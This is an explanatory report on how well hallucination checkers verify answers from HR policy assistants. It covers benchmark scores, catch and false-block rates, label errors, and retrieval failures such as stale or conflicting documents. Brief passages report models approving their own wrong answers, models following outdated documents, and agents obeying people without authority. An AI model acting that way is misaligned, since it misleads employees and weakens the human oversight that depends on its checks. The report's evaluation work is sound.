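In this collection, b, the share of answers that are wrong, is 33 percent. If an assistant gave wrong answers only 2 percent of the time, MiniCheck's 65 percent catch rate would give a soundness of 99.3 percent. If the assistant were wrong 1 percent of the time, soundness would be 99 percent with no checker at all. Rather than soundness, an employer comparing products would learn more from the catch rate and the false-block rate, which don't change just because wrong answers become rarer.

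The 99.4 percent soundness figure is also less certain than the number of decisions suggests, because the test has only 186 distinct wrong answers, each judged three times. On similar material, the true miss rate could plausibly be 4 or 5 percent instead of 1.8 percent, which would put soundness below 99 percent.

AWS's advertising uses a different term, accuracy. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) gives no test set or definition for the figure in its title. Accuracy normally means the share of all verdicts that are correct. By that measure, Automated Reasoning checks scored 42.4 percent on ConditionalQA-logic because they rejected so many right answers. Rejecting everything would have scored 33 percent, and SelfCheckGPT scored highest, at 83.8 percent. AWS's other announcement leaves ambiguous translations out of its 99 percent, which removes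 many of the cases where the checker fails to approve a right answer. A buyer could easily take the advertised figure to mean that the checker makes one mistake in every hundred answers, which this test does not support.

### Unvetted rules, altered answers and faulty labels

The test put Automated Reasoning checks at a disadvantage, partly because nobody had vetted the logical rules. Vetting reduced false blocks in the Ryanair test, so an employer that vetted its own rules might see a false-block rate well below 85 percent, although the checks could still block more than half of correct answers.

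Other features of the test may make all the checkers look better than they would in use. Changing "yes" to "no" creates a direct contradiction, while a real assistant might apply the right rule to the wrong group of employees or add a plausible but false detail. An and colleagues say their altered answers may not fully represent the errors language models make, and leave tests on natural errors to future work. Every checker also had the right page, as in Cheung's study.

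AWS's commercial interest is another reason for caution. Its researchers chose the measure, the prompts and the settings for competing methods. Their version of the collection isn't public, so outsiders can't inspect the altered answers or repeat the test exactly. The researchers did publish the full counts needed to calculate their product's false-block rate, including those that make it look bad.

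Some of the stored answers may also be wrong. Xiao and Cai (2026) audited the original ConditionalQA in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* and found faulty answers in the part that AWS used. Two concern the workplace. In one, an employer announces 25 redundancies without a full consultation, and the question is whether this is acceptable. The stored answer is an unconditional yes, even though the government page says employers should always consult and that dismissals without consultation "will almost certainly be unfair".

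The other question asks who may accompany an employee to a grievance meeting, apart from a colleague or a union representative. The stored answer includes both, even though the question excludes them. If these answers are among AWS's 377, correctly rejecting them would have counted as a false block.

Xiao and Cai picked out individual cases and didn't estimate how common such labeling errors are. A few wrong labels couldn't explain a false-block rate of 85 percent, but they matter more for the lenient checkers, which block fewer answers. If 3 percent of the supposedly right answers were wrong and SelfCheckGPT rejected them all, those answers would make up about a fifth of its false blocks.

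## How do the best checkers of 2026 score on larger benchmarks?

The tests on handbooks and government rules use a few hundred answers each. Much larger benchmarks exist, but none consists of employers' policies. On the best-known one, the leading checkers of November 2026 score about 79.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. These checkers do far better on some kinds of text than on others, and checkers with nearly the same score can miss very different shares of wrong claims.

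### LLM-AggreFact and balanced accuracy

LLM-AggreFact combines 11 datasets in which people labelled whether a document supports a claim. The MiniCheck paper introduced it in 2024. Its test set has 29,320 claims, more than half from RAGTruth. The rest come from sources such as news summaries, meeting summaries, Wikipedia and answers from AI search engines.

The public leaderboard for LLM-AggreFact ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, the mean of the two rates of correct verdicts:

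balanced accuracy = (catch rate + share of supported claims kept) / 2

The share of supported claims kept is 1 minus the false-block rate. A checker that approves everything keeps every supported claim but catches no errors, so it scores 50 percent. Its ordinary accuracy on RAGTruth would be a misleading 92 percent, because 92 percent of the claims there are supported.

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) compared an LLM judge's verdicts with the researchers' own on whether 105 responses from recent models were accurate descriptions. The judge agreed with the researchers on 102, or 97 percent. But it approved all 105 responses, including the only three inaccurate ones, so its balanced accuracy was 50 percent.

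The leaderboard calculates balanced accuracy for each collection and averages the 11 results with equal weight. RAGTruth, with 16,371 claims, therefore counts as much as AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries with 57 unsupported claims. Catching one more of those 57 would raise a checker's overall score by 0.08 points.

### The November 2026 standings

Hobbs and Hinson checked the leaderboard on 15 November 2026. Decision models held the top five places:

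| Model | Company | Average |
|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | Bespoke Labs | 79.5 |
| Clef | Cloudflare | 79.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | Perplexity | 78.7 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | TypeSafe | 78.7 |
| d1-ultra | Liquid AI | 78.5 |

Their own product, GauntletScore, combines two decision models with a general language model and scored 79.51. That is 0.06 points above nimble-v4-max's unrounded score, a gap smaller than what one news-summary claim adds to a score. GauntletScore's 95 percent interval (78.5 to 80.5) includes the scores of all five competitors, so the order at the top means very little.

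The kinds of mistake differ much more. Hobbs and Hinson also tested GauntletScore's three component models separately, without naming them. The figures below come from a sample of 2,992 claims, 272 from each collection.

| Checker | Catch rate | False-block rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 77.5% | 17.5% | 80.0% |
| Decision model A alone | 67.8% | 10.5% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B alone | 66.6% | 11.0% | 77.8% |
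| General language model alone | 79.5% | 20.3% | 79.6% |

On the full test set, the two decision models each blocked about 11 percent of supported claims and missed about 33 percent of unsupported ones. The general language model missed only a fifth of unsupported claims but blocked almost twice as many supported ones. These differences nearly cancel out, so its balanced accuracy is only 1 to 2 points higher.

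### Easy and hard collections

GauntletScore's balanced accuracy ranges from 60 to 91 percent across the 11 collections. These seven show the spread:

| Collection | Kind of text | Catch rate | False-block rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVEAL | Step-by-step reasoning | 85% | 4% | 91% |
| LFQA | Long answers to questions | 89% | 10% | 89% |
| RAGTruth | Answers and summaries from supplied text | 91% | 15% | 88% |
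| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences and their sources | 93% | 29% | 82% |
| ClaimVerify | AI search engines' answers | 69% | 14% | 78% |
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries | 58% | 5% | 76% |
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 60% | 40% | 60% |

The leading decision models do no better on ExpertQA, where they all score between 59 and 61 percent.

The same checker, with the same settings, makes opposite errors on WiCE and AggreFact-CNN. On WiCE it catches nearly all the unsupported claims but also blocks many supported ones, often because it rejects a fair paraphrase or treats a trivial missing detail as an error. On the news summaries in AggreFact-CNN it blocks very little and misses 24 of the 57 unsupported claims. Decision model A misses 36 of them. These summaries are usually right except for one detail, such as a time or quantity, so they resemble a policy answer with one wrong figure.

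### Errors made to order

Test collections are easier to build if someone asks a language model to write wrong answers. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compares how detectors perform on these deliberate errors and on errors that models made while trying to answer correctly.

The deliberate errors came from HaluEval, for which GPT-3.5 wrote incorrect answers on request. The natural ones came from existing collections and from TRIVIA+, a new set of 3,224 answers that three language models wrote from supplied text. Up to six trained annotators labelled each sentence of these answers. About 35 percent of the answers contained a statement that the text contradicted or did not support.

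In this test, faulty answers are the positive class for F1. The table shows F1 and the approximate balanced accuracy calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Detector | HaluEval (made to order) | RAGTruth questions (natural) | TRIVIA+ (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trained on each collection | 0.996 (99.6%) | 0.67 (81%) | 0.66 (74%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge | 0.83 (82%) | 0.62 (83%) | 0.69 (77%) |
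| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.87 (87%) | 0.35 (59%) | 0.68 (75%) |

No detector reached an F1 of 0.7 on natural errors. The trained model's result is the clearest warning, because that model had scored nearly perfectly on errors produced on request. Those errors evidently have a recognisable style, and a detector can learn it without learning to compare an answer with its source.

For the judge, however, much of the fall in F1 comes from errors being rarer in RAGTruth, where about 18 percent of answers are wrong, compared with half in HaluEval. A checker with the same catch rate and false-block rate has a lower F1 when errors are rarer. The judge's balanced accuracy was about the same on both collections but dropped on TRIVIA+, where the judge caught 82 percent of faulty answers and blocked about 29 percent of good ones.

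SelfCheckGPT looked strong on AWS's altered government answers but did badly on the RAGTruth questions. There it caught 92 percent of the faulty answers, but it also blocked roughly 73 percent of the good ones. On TRIVIA+ it was nearly as good as the judge, so its usefulness seems to depend heavily on the kind of question.

Every detector scored lower on long source texts. On TRIVIA+, the judge's F1 was 0.72 for texts of 1,000 to 5,000 characters and 0.62 for longer ones, while the trained model's fell from 0.70 to 0.50. Chen and colleagues don't give the share of faulty answers in each group, so a lower share among the longer texts might explain some of the drop. Hobbs and Hinson found a smaller decline using balanced accuracy, which that share doesn't affect. GauntletScore got 81 percent on documents under 200 words and 77 percent on those of 800 words or more.

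Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and the models that wrote the TRIVIA+ answers are from 2024 or earlier. A current judge might do better, but a current assistant's errors may be harder to spot.

### Ranking answers with AUROC

Balanced accuracy and F1 depend on the chosen threshold, but AUROC, the measure used earlier for resampling methods, does not. AUROC is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer gets the higher support score, with ties counting as half. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.2 and 0.7, and three right answers score 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The right answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

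AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the catch rate against the false-block rate at every possible threshold. A checker gives verdicts only after someone picks a threshold, so an AUROC of 0.83 doesn't mean that 83 percent of its verdicts are correct.

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) uses AUROC to compare two kinds of check on 2,700 RAGTruth responses. The first extracts values from a response, looks for exact or close matches in the source text and tests whether related figures add up. The second is an LLM judge. The researchers work for FlowX.AI, which sells AI systems to companies.

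| Check | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Value matching | 0.640 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge | 0.846 |
| GPT-5.4-mini as a judge | 0.843 |
| Value matching averaged with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.841 |
| Value matching averaged with GPT-5.4-mini | 0.837 |

Averaging the two scores made the ranking slightly worse because of the weaker check. A related measure that gives more weight to the most suspicious answers rose by about 0.01, so the combination has some value. Răduță and colleagues suggest learning the weights from data or letting either check block an answer on its own.

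Value matching was weakest on question answering, the task closest to a policy assistant's, with an AUROC of 0.569. On responses that described a structured record, its AUROC was 0.667. Răduță and colleagues call it a strong detector for that kind of text, citing an F1 of 0.776. But flagging every response would have given an F1 of 0.78, because their figures imply that about 64 percent of those responses contained an error.

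Even a weak ranking can be useful if the employer is willing to withhold many responses. Without any checking, 65.1 percent of the responses had no labelled errors. Withholding the fifth with the lowest value-matching scores raised that to 67.4 percent, and withholding the lower half raised it to 76.0 percent. Withholding half removed about two thirds of the faulty responses, but also 42 percent of the good ones.

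### Wrong and ambiguous labels

The people who labelled the data made some of the errors in these tests. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for bad labels in 1,749 items from 14 collections, including all 11 in LLM-AggreFact.

The researchers had four language models judge every item and kept those where at least one model disagreed with the label. Three LLM judges then assessed whether the dissenting model's reasoning was complete, logical and faithful. That left 344 items, and two researchers read each one.

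| Finding | Items | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| The label was wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| The item was ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

When a model gave a well-argued objection to a label, it was clearly mistaken only one time in five.

In the largest group of ambiguous items, 38 percent, the document gave incomplete or indirect information. In another 30 percent, the wording could reasonably mean more than one thing. Others depended on background knowledge or on how exact a number had to be, such as whether a document that gives 1,000.3 supports a claim of 1,000. Policy answers raise the same questions. If a handbook requires "12 months' continuous service", one reviewer might accept "a year with the company" and another might reject it because it leaves out "continuous".

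Bad labels limit how high a checker can score. A checker that judged every clear item in this sample correctly would score about 89 percent if the labels on the ambiguous items were no better than coin tosses. The sample isn't representative, though, because Seo and colleagues had already discarded many unverifiable claims. They warn against applying their 16 percent figure to the full collections.

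Most of the mistakes were also items wrongly labelled unsupported. After the corrections and removals, the number of items labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21 in the AggreFact-CNN sample and from 50 to 29 in the ExpertQA sample. Some of the misses the leaderboard counts on these two collections are therefore probably correct approvals, which may help explain the low catch rates there.

Cleaning the data moved MiniCheck from second to fifth of nine models and OpenAI's o1 from third to second. The macro-F1 score for o1, which averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, rose from 72.7 to 85.4. Part of that rise was inevitable, because the researchers looked for bad labels only among items where models' answers differed from the label. They excluded the four models used in that search from the ranking, but other models' answers tend to differ from the labels in similar ways.

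A checker's score is even less reliable when a language model writes the labels. Chen and colleagues had a model label TRIVIA+, and it was right about 75 percent of the time. A judge prompted with a few examples had an F1 of 0.93 against the model's labels but only 0.69 against the human labels. An employer that saves money by having one model grade another's verdicts could easily think its checker was nearly perfect.

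### Do the newest frontier models judge better?

Newer and larger models are slightly better judges, but part of the difference is in how strictly they judge. Do Rosario and Atef gave the same 495 LLM-AggreFact claims to GPT-6 Astra and to Jev. GPT-6 Astra's balanced accuracy, averaged the way the leaderboard does it, was 73.8 percent and Jev's was 73.3 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. Both scores are below Jev's leaderboard average, probably because some of the 11 samples were very small. The RAGTruth sample, for example, had only four unsupported claims.

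GPT-6 Astra missed fewer unsupported claims than Jev but, judging by the published counts, also blocked about 27 percent of supported claims, compared with 18 percent for Jev. Hobbs and Hinson found the same pattern with their unnamed general language model, so it is less likely to be the result of a single prompt or sample.

A higher reasoning setting cut GPT-6 Astra's misses only from 14 to 13 percent. But the prompt told it not to write out its reasoning, and even at the higher setting it typically used only 21 tokens of hidden reasoning, so the test doesn't show what longer reasoning would achieve. In AWS's comparison on government rules, extended thinking reduced a judge's false blocks considerably.

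Both models were wrong on the same 66 of the 495 claims, three times as many as expected if their errors were independent. Some of those 66 claims may be mislabeled rather than shared mistakes, given what Seo and colleagues found.

Models from 2025 had a modest lead over small specialised checkers. Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, tested both on six of the LLM-AggreFact collections. GPT-5 had an average macro-F1 of 85.9, compared with 81.4 for MiniCheck and 83.7 for an 8-billion-parameter model the researchers trained.

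GPT-5 was much weaker when it had to name the type of error. Bai and colleagues planted six types of error in some summaries of news and encyclopedia articles and left others unaltered. GPT-5 correctly labelled only 41 percent of the unaltered summaries as error-free, compared with 85 percent for the older GPT-4o. So a newer model can flag more text without being more accurate, and an HR team that wants a reason with every flag may get a wrong one.

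Model size seems to matter most when a claim depends on several facts. On Hover, which requires combining information from different documents, Seo and colleagues measured a macro-F1 of 74.9 for MiniCheck and 85.3 for o1 with nine worked examples in its prompt. On CoverBench, which includes tables and other complex formats, the scores were 59.3 and 75.1. Training a small model on synthetic multi-step claims narrowed the gap. Worked examples also improved nearly every general model the team tried, and adding them costs an employer very little.

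Access to the source text affects a judge's accuracy more than the choice of judge does. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested three judges on LLM-AggreFact, where the most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Their balanced accuracy was between 56.5 and 58.7 percent without the source text, and between 77.5 and 79.5 percent with it.

In one of their RAGTruth examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that the passages didn't say. A judge that saw only this answer approved it all three times because it sounded careful. When the judge also had the passages, it found a price range of $100 to $300 per square foot and flagged the answer. A policy assistant could easily make the same mistake by saying that the handbook gives no figure for parental leave when it does, and its answer would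 sound just as careful.

### From these benchmarks to HR text

The trade-off between misses and false blocks should carry over to HR text, because it appears with every kind of checker and in nearly every collection, but the exact rates won't. GauntletScore's catch rate on individual collections runs from 58 to 93 percent, and the results don't show where an employer's handbook would fall in that range. RAGTruth's questions are the closest in form to an employee's, since a model answers them from a few retrieved passages. But they come from web searches, and an employee's question more often requires applying a general rule to one person.

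Checkers are also likely to have difficulty with multi-step claims about workplace policy. A leave rule whose service condition is in another section is closer to Hover than to most of LLM-AggreFact, so a small checker's leaderboard score probably overstates how well it would handle such rules.

A threshold that suits one benchmark often suits another poorly. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng et al., 2026) used Jev to detect ten kinds of AI misbehaviour, including hallucination, on dozens of benchmarks. Jev usually ranked the cases well, with a median AUROC of 0.886, but its average probability on a given benchmark was typically 12.5 percentage points away from the true rate of misbehaviour. Resetting the threshold with ten labelled examples raised the median F1 from 0.71 to 0.79. On the benchmarks with the most reliable labels, though, ten examples made the results slightly worse, so an HR department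 would be wise to label many more.

High-confidence verdicts were more useful. When Guo and colleagues kept only the half of Jev's verdicts furthest from 0.5, median accuracy rose from 79 to 93 percent. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, the two decision models both approved a claim with high confidence in about a fifth of cases, and 98.7 percent of those claims were supported. An employer could first confirm that confident approvals are as reliable on its own questions, then show answers approved this way immediately and send the rest to a stricter checker or a person.

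Retrieval also affects the checker's results. Kumar and colleagues found that hiding the right source among ten irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors a judge found by 2 to 5 percentage points. When the judge saw only the most relevant 11 percent of the source, it still found 98 percent of the errors it had found with the full text. A checker therefore doesn't need the whole handbook, as long as retrieval finds both the rule and its exceptions.

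An employer testing a checker on its own text should use mistakes its assistant has made, because invented ones may be too easy to catch. Two people who know the policies should label each answer separately and discuss the ones they disagree on. TRIVIA+'s trained annotators were right only about 77 percent of the time individually, and 89 percent of the time when two of them agreed. The reviewers should also decide beforehand whether an answer that omits a condition counts as wrong, or the results will partly reflect their disagreement about that.

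## Which wrong answers pass every check against the text?

A checker could judge perfectly whether the source text supports an answer and still approve a wrong one, because the text itself can be wrong for the person asking. Scores that measure only grounding, such as the faithfulness score in *WinSyn* (2026), can't show how often this happens.

In the examples below, the employee with 8 months' service asks how much paid parental leave they get. The right answer is 6 weeks, except in the last row, where the law guarantees 10.

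| Problem | What retrieval returns | Answer the checker approves |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated version | The old handbook, which gives everyone 12 weeks | "12 weeks" |
| Rule for another group | A warehouse union's agreement, which gives employees 18 weeks from their first day | "18 weeks" |
| Missing exception | The general rule of 16 weeks, without the separate passage on new employees | "16 weeks" |
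| Conflicting documents | The current handbook and a benefits leaflet that gives everyone 14 weeks | "14 weeks" |
| Handbook at odds with the law | The current handbook, which gives new employees 6 weeks | "6 weeks" |

Each answer follows from a retrieved passage, so a more accurate entailment model would only approve it with more confidence. A checker needs information from outside the passage to catch the error.

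### Outdated versions

An old leave rule resembles the question about as closely as the current one does. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from 30 days to 60. Both versions have nearly the same cosine similarity to the question, so a search based on similarity can't identify which is in force.

Even when the current rule ranks first in the search results, old versions further down can mislead the model. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) compared ways of storing 892 real facts that had changed over time, such as which team a player belongs to. Two of the storage methods returned the same top result for every test question, but when the statements carried no dates, the accuracy of the answers differed by 29.5 percentage points with one model and 65.6 with another. The method with fewer outdated statements in its top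 five results gave more accurate answers.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured how readily models follow outdated text, using 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had reversed. Models were given one outdated document on questions they had already answered correctly. A Llama model then got 30 percent of its answers wrong and a Qwen model 37 percent. When the prompt also included an instruction to follow the document, the rates rose to 66 and 75 percent. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. Policy assistants usually carry a similar instruction, and they have no prior knowledge of the employer's leave rules that could contradict an old handbook.

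The most direct control is to label every passage with its version and search only the current version. Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *VersionRAG* on 355 versions of five amended UK Acts. Depending on the model, ordinary retrieval led to right answers on 21 to 26 percent of questions, and their version-aware system did so on 68 to 75 percent. Some of the questions were about what had changed between versions, which employees would seldom ask.

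A simple system may give an employer most of this benefit. On software manuals, filtering by document and version labels reached 85.5 percent accuracy, compared with 40.5 percent for ordinary retrieval with the same model. A graph of the versions did no better than the filter until the researchers added a record of what had changed, which raised accuracy to 94.4 percent.

Publication dates alone are a weak substitute. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document at two dates, one while the guidance still applied and one after its replacement, and the models barely changed their answers. When the prompt included the date the old guidance stopped applying, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. A label such as "replaced on 1 January 2026" should therefore help both the checker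 and the assistant more than "published in 2023".

Ranking newer documents higher reduced the errors by only 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, and wrong dates could favour the outdated text. Filtering out old versions can't fix a poor search either. *ContextNest* (2026) describes a 30-question test by the developers of a document-control system. With archived versions in the index, a keyword search led to 28 right answers, and one of the errors confidently described a retired standard. Without the archive, the same kind of search led to 27, partly because it sometimes missed the relevant document.

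### Rules for another country, union or grade

The warehouse agreement may be current and accurate, but it doesn't apply to this employee. If the software that split the document separated the rule from the heading with the union's name, the checker receives only "Employees get 18 weeks from their first day", which fully supports the wrong answer.

The employer can supply the missing facts (country, grade, union, contract type and start date) from its personnel records. These facts can limit the search to passages that apply, and the checker can add them to the claim. The checker would then test "An employee outside the warehouse agreement gets 18 weeks", which the passage doesn't support if it still has a label showing whom it covers. SAP's near-duplicate articles for different regions would need the same treatment.

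There is little evidence on how well this works. Stuhlmann and colleagues note that their filter could easily take another label, such as locale, but they tested it only with version labels. The labels also have to be correct, because the filter would still let through a passage wrongly marked as applying to all staff.

Some rules depend on a document that isn't in the collection. In a case from Xiao and Cai, a UK government page states that a family member may be able to attend a grievance meeting, "depending on the HR procedure where you work". The benchmark's stored answer to one question includes the family member but omits that condition. Someone who wants to know whether their brother can attend needs their own employer's procedure, which a check against the government page can't provide.

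### Exceptions that retrieval misses

In this case, retrieval never returned the service condition, so the assistant that answered "16 weeks" and the checker both had only the general rule. If the assistant had read the condition and left it out, a good checker could have found the omission.

Some checkers also ignore completeness by design. A judging prompt in *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) counts an incomplete answer as faithful if it is grounded in the supplied text.

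A sufficiency test checks whether the retrieved text contains enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the text as sufficient if there is some plausible answer to the question given the information in the text. The test needs no reference answer, so it can run before the assistant writes anything. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, classified 93 percent of 115 human-labelled cases correctly.

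Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, tried that method with GPT-4o on 11 collections, and its accuracy ranged from 59 to 88 percent. They also tried asking a model five times what information was missing, picking the most typical reply, and checking that the information was absent. This did better on nine collections and worse on the other two, with accuracy from 58 to 89 percent. Repeating the question was useful because a model could reach opposite verdicts on the same text.

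For parental leave, the result would depend on how the handbook words the rule. "Eligible employees get 16 weeks" should fail because it doesn't specify who is eligible, while "Employees get 16 weeks" should pass because it gives a plausible answer. The test would also pass the old handbook, because Joren and colleagues deliberately allow for text that contains an incorrect answer. The test is more useful when retrieval returns both leave rules but nobody has supplied the employee's start date, since the text then supports two answers without showing which applies.

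A checker could also search for passages that would show the answer is wrong, using queries such as "parental leave, less than 12 months' service". It would have to judge the results together, because scoring passages separately can't reveal a missing step or an unresolved conflict (*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, 2026).

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence*, tested something close to this on AI agents' records of long conversations. An existing system retrieved all the necessary evidence for only 68.8 percent of questions. Their system searches more widely at the start, lists what is still missing and searches again. It retrieved all the evidence for 92.8 percent of questions and raised the share of right answers from 80.7 to 91.4 percent. Handbooks may be harder in one respect, because a question about a conversation often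 makes clear what is missing, while "How much leave do I get?" gives no sign of an exception for new employees.

### Conflicts between documents and with the law

As with the old handbook, a checker that keeps only the best match will approve the leaflet's "14 weeks". A checker that reads both documents might notice the conflict, but models are poor at this. No system in one fact-checking competition scored above 0.1 on claims where the evidence was insufficient or conflicting (*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, 2026). Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues tested five models on questions about medicines, and contradictions between similar documents made the answers less accurate (*Contradictions in Context*, 2025).

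The employer can check for conflicts when it adds a document, so the check doesn't delay the employee. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a system that compares each new passage with similar ones from other files. A language model judges whether they conflict, and a person decides which to keep. The researchers tested it by uploading 100 documents in two versions, in which some passages gave different answers to the same question. The model found 78.7 percent of the conflicts it was shown, and 95.1 percent of the conflicts it flagged were real.

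Before the check, the assistant received a passage with the wrong answer for 85 percent of the affected questions. After the check, this fell to 18 percent, though the experiment simulated a reviewer who always chose correctly. The share of right answers rose only from 61.0 to 63.5 percent, which could be chance. The rise was small partly because the assistant seldom repeated the false detail even without the check.

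The conflicts the model missed were typically between passages identical except for one name or number. The model detected the difference but classified it as immaterial. This is a concern for handbooks, where a leave rule might change from 12 weeks to 14. An ordinary text comparison between versions would easily find that change, so an employer would do well to use one alongside the model.

Zahweh and colleagues also ran a second check on the top five passages when a user asked a question. It found about 65 percent of the conflicts, and 69 percent of its warnings were right. *LegalWiz* (2025) cites earlier work in which trained annotators also missed many contradictions in long documents. Translating a policy into logic can expose other contradictions, as it did with Ryanair's refund rules.

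Finding a conflict between documents doesn't settle which one prevails. In Panavas and colleagues' office tasks, the best agent met every requirement in only 36.2 percent of trials, and one common failure was obeying a plausible request from someone without the authority to make it. The checker could apply an explicit order of precedence if it were given one, such as a rule that the handbook overrides leaflets.

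In the last row of the table, the handbook is current, complete and written for this employee, but the law entitles them to 10 weeks. AWS's logic checker would also approve "6 weeks", because its rules come from the same handbook. An employer could add the relevant statutes to the search and give them precedence, but Stuhlmann and colleagues' results on amended Acts suggest that ordinary retrieval would often return the wrong version of the law. Having a lawyer review the handbook whenever the law changes is more dependable than relying on a runtime checker, which has only a few seconds to decide.

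### Questions with a false premise

Suppose the employee asks, "Since I get 20 weeks, how much notice do I have to give?" The assistant correctly answers that the handbook requires 8 weeks' notice. A checker that examines only the answer finds no error, because the false figure is in the question, and the employee goes on planning for 20 weeks.

Models seldom correct such assumptions without prompting. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compares several ways of making models challenge false premises. Models that simply answered the question rarely rejected a false premise. Methods that extracted the premise and checked it caught far more false premises but also rejected many true ones.

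The small verifier MiniCheck rejected 97 percent of false premises in questions built from a public database, but accepted only 46 percent of true ones, even with all the relevant passages supplied. On cancer questions, it accepted about 10 percent of true premises. Gemini 3 Flash did better on the database questions when it could search the web, rejecting 94 percent of false premises and accepting 76 percent of true ones.

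Wang and colleagues found a false premise in about 13 of 100 questions from real chatbot users. At that rate, 1,000 questions with one premise each would contain about 130 false premises. MiniCheck, at its better rates, would catch about 126 of them but would also challenge about 470 of the 870 true premises, so almost four in five of its challenges would be mistaken.

Wagner found the same difficulty in models of up to 14 billion parameters. When asked directly whether a question's premise was sound, the models reached an AUROC of 0.67 at best. Telling a model to check premises before answering made it challenge true premises as well as false ones, with a false-challenge rate of 57 percent.

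A policy assistant has an advantage because the user's premise is often about a rule in the handbook. The checker could turn "I get 20 weeks" into a claim about this employee and compare it with the leave policy. Wang and colleagues trace the mistaken challenges to checkers that reject whatever they can't verify. An employer could reduce these mistakes by having the checker challenge a premise only when the handbook contradicts it, though some false premises would then get through.

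### Questions the documents don't answer

An assistant can also answer when its documents contain nothing relevant. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested how often three commercial retrieval products do this. The researchers collected one web document for each of 1,000 short factual questions. In 18 cases the document turned out not to contain the answer, and they kept those questions to test whether the products would decline. In August 2026 they asked each product all 1,000 questions three times, so each made 54 attempts at the unanswerable ones.

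| Product | Declined, all questions | Right when it answered | Unanswerable questions answered | Of those, factually right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | 11.1% | 97.5% | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 6 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 98.0% | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 6 |
| Google Gemini | 0.2% | 97.0% | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 33 |

The products were almost equally accurate when they answered, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would miss the main difference between them. The researchers therefore also used a score that penalises errors:

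Q = P(correct) − 4 × P(wrong)

A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −4 and declining scores 0, so a product gains by answering only if its probability of being right exceeds 0.8. The researchers counted every answer to an unanswerable question as wrong, even if it was factually right. OpenAI's product scored 0.86, Gemini 0.79 and CustomGPT.ai 0.77.

The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, though their product came last of the three on this measure. The test had only 18 unanswerable questions, so CustomGPT.ai's lead over OpenAI in declining them is not meaningful, but the gap between those two and Gemini is too large to be chance. Only OpenAI's product and Gemini had an instruction to decline when the documents lacked the answer.

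Many of the ungrounded answers were right because the questions concerned public facts that a model could have learned in training. It would not have learned a company's leave policy that way. Although Do Rosario and colleagues expect more fabrication on private documents, they didn't test any.

A working checker should flag an answer with no support in the text. Confirming that the answer comes with sources is not enough. On the answerable questions, CustomGPT.ai gave 64 wrong answers and Gemini gave 70. CustomGPT.ai cited sources for 98 percent of its wrong answers, and all of Gemini's had retrieved passages attached. Those sources may not have contained the answer, so the checker has to read them.

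### When the writer and the checker make the same mistake

Estimating the remaining risk by multiplying error rates assumes that a miss is equally likely for every wrong answer, whatever caused the error. For example, if the assistant is wrong 5 percent of the time and the checker misses 20 percent of wrong answers, an estimated 1 percent of all answers would be wrong and get through. Adding a second checker with the same miss rate would reduce the estimate to 0.2 percent.

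Errors that come from the source text break that assumption, because every checker that relies on the same passage will miss them. Let s be the share of wrong answers that match a faulty source text, m each checker's miss rate on other errors, and k the number of checkers. If the checkers' other misses are independent, the overall miss rate is

s + (1 − s)mᵏ.

For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a quarter of them match a faulty source, and m is 20 percent:

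| Checkers | Wrong answers passed, by simple multiplication | Wrong answers passed, allowing for the source text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 0.4 | about 13 |

More checkers can't bring the number below 12.5, and resampling has the same limit.

Even the second estimate is optimistic, because models also misread good text in similar ways, as GPT-6 Astra and Jev did. The overlap is worse when a model checks its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images, without revealing which model had written each answer. Models were consistently more likely to accept their own wrong answers, even after the researchers allowed for how lenient each model was and how convincing its errors were.

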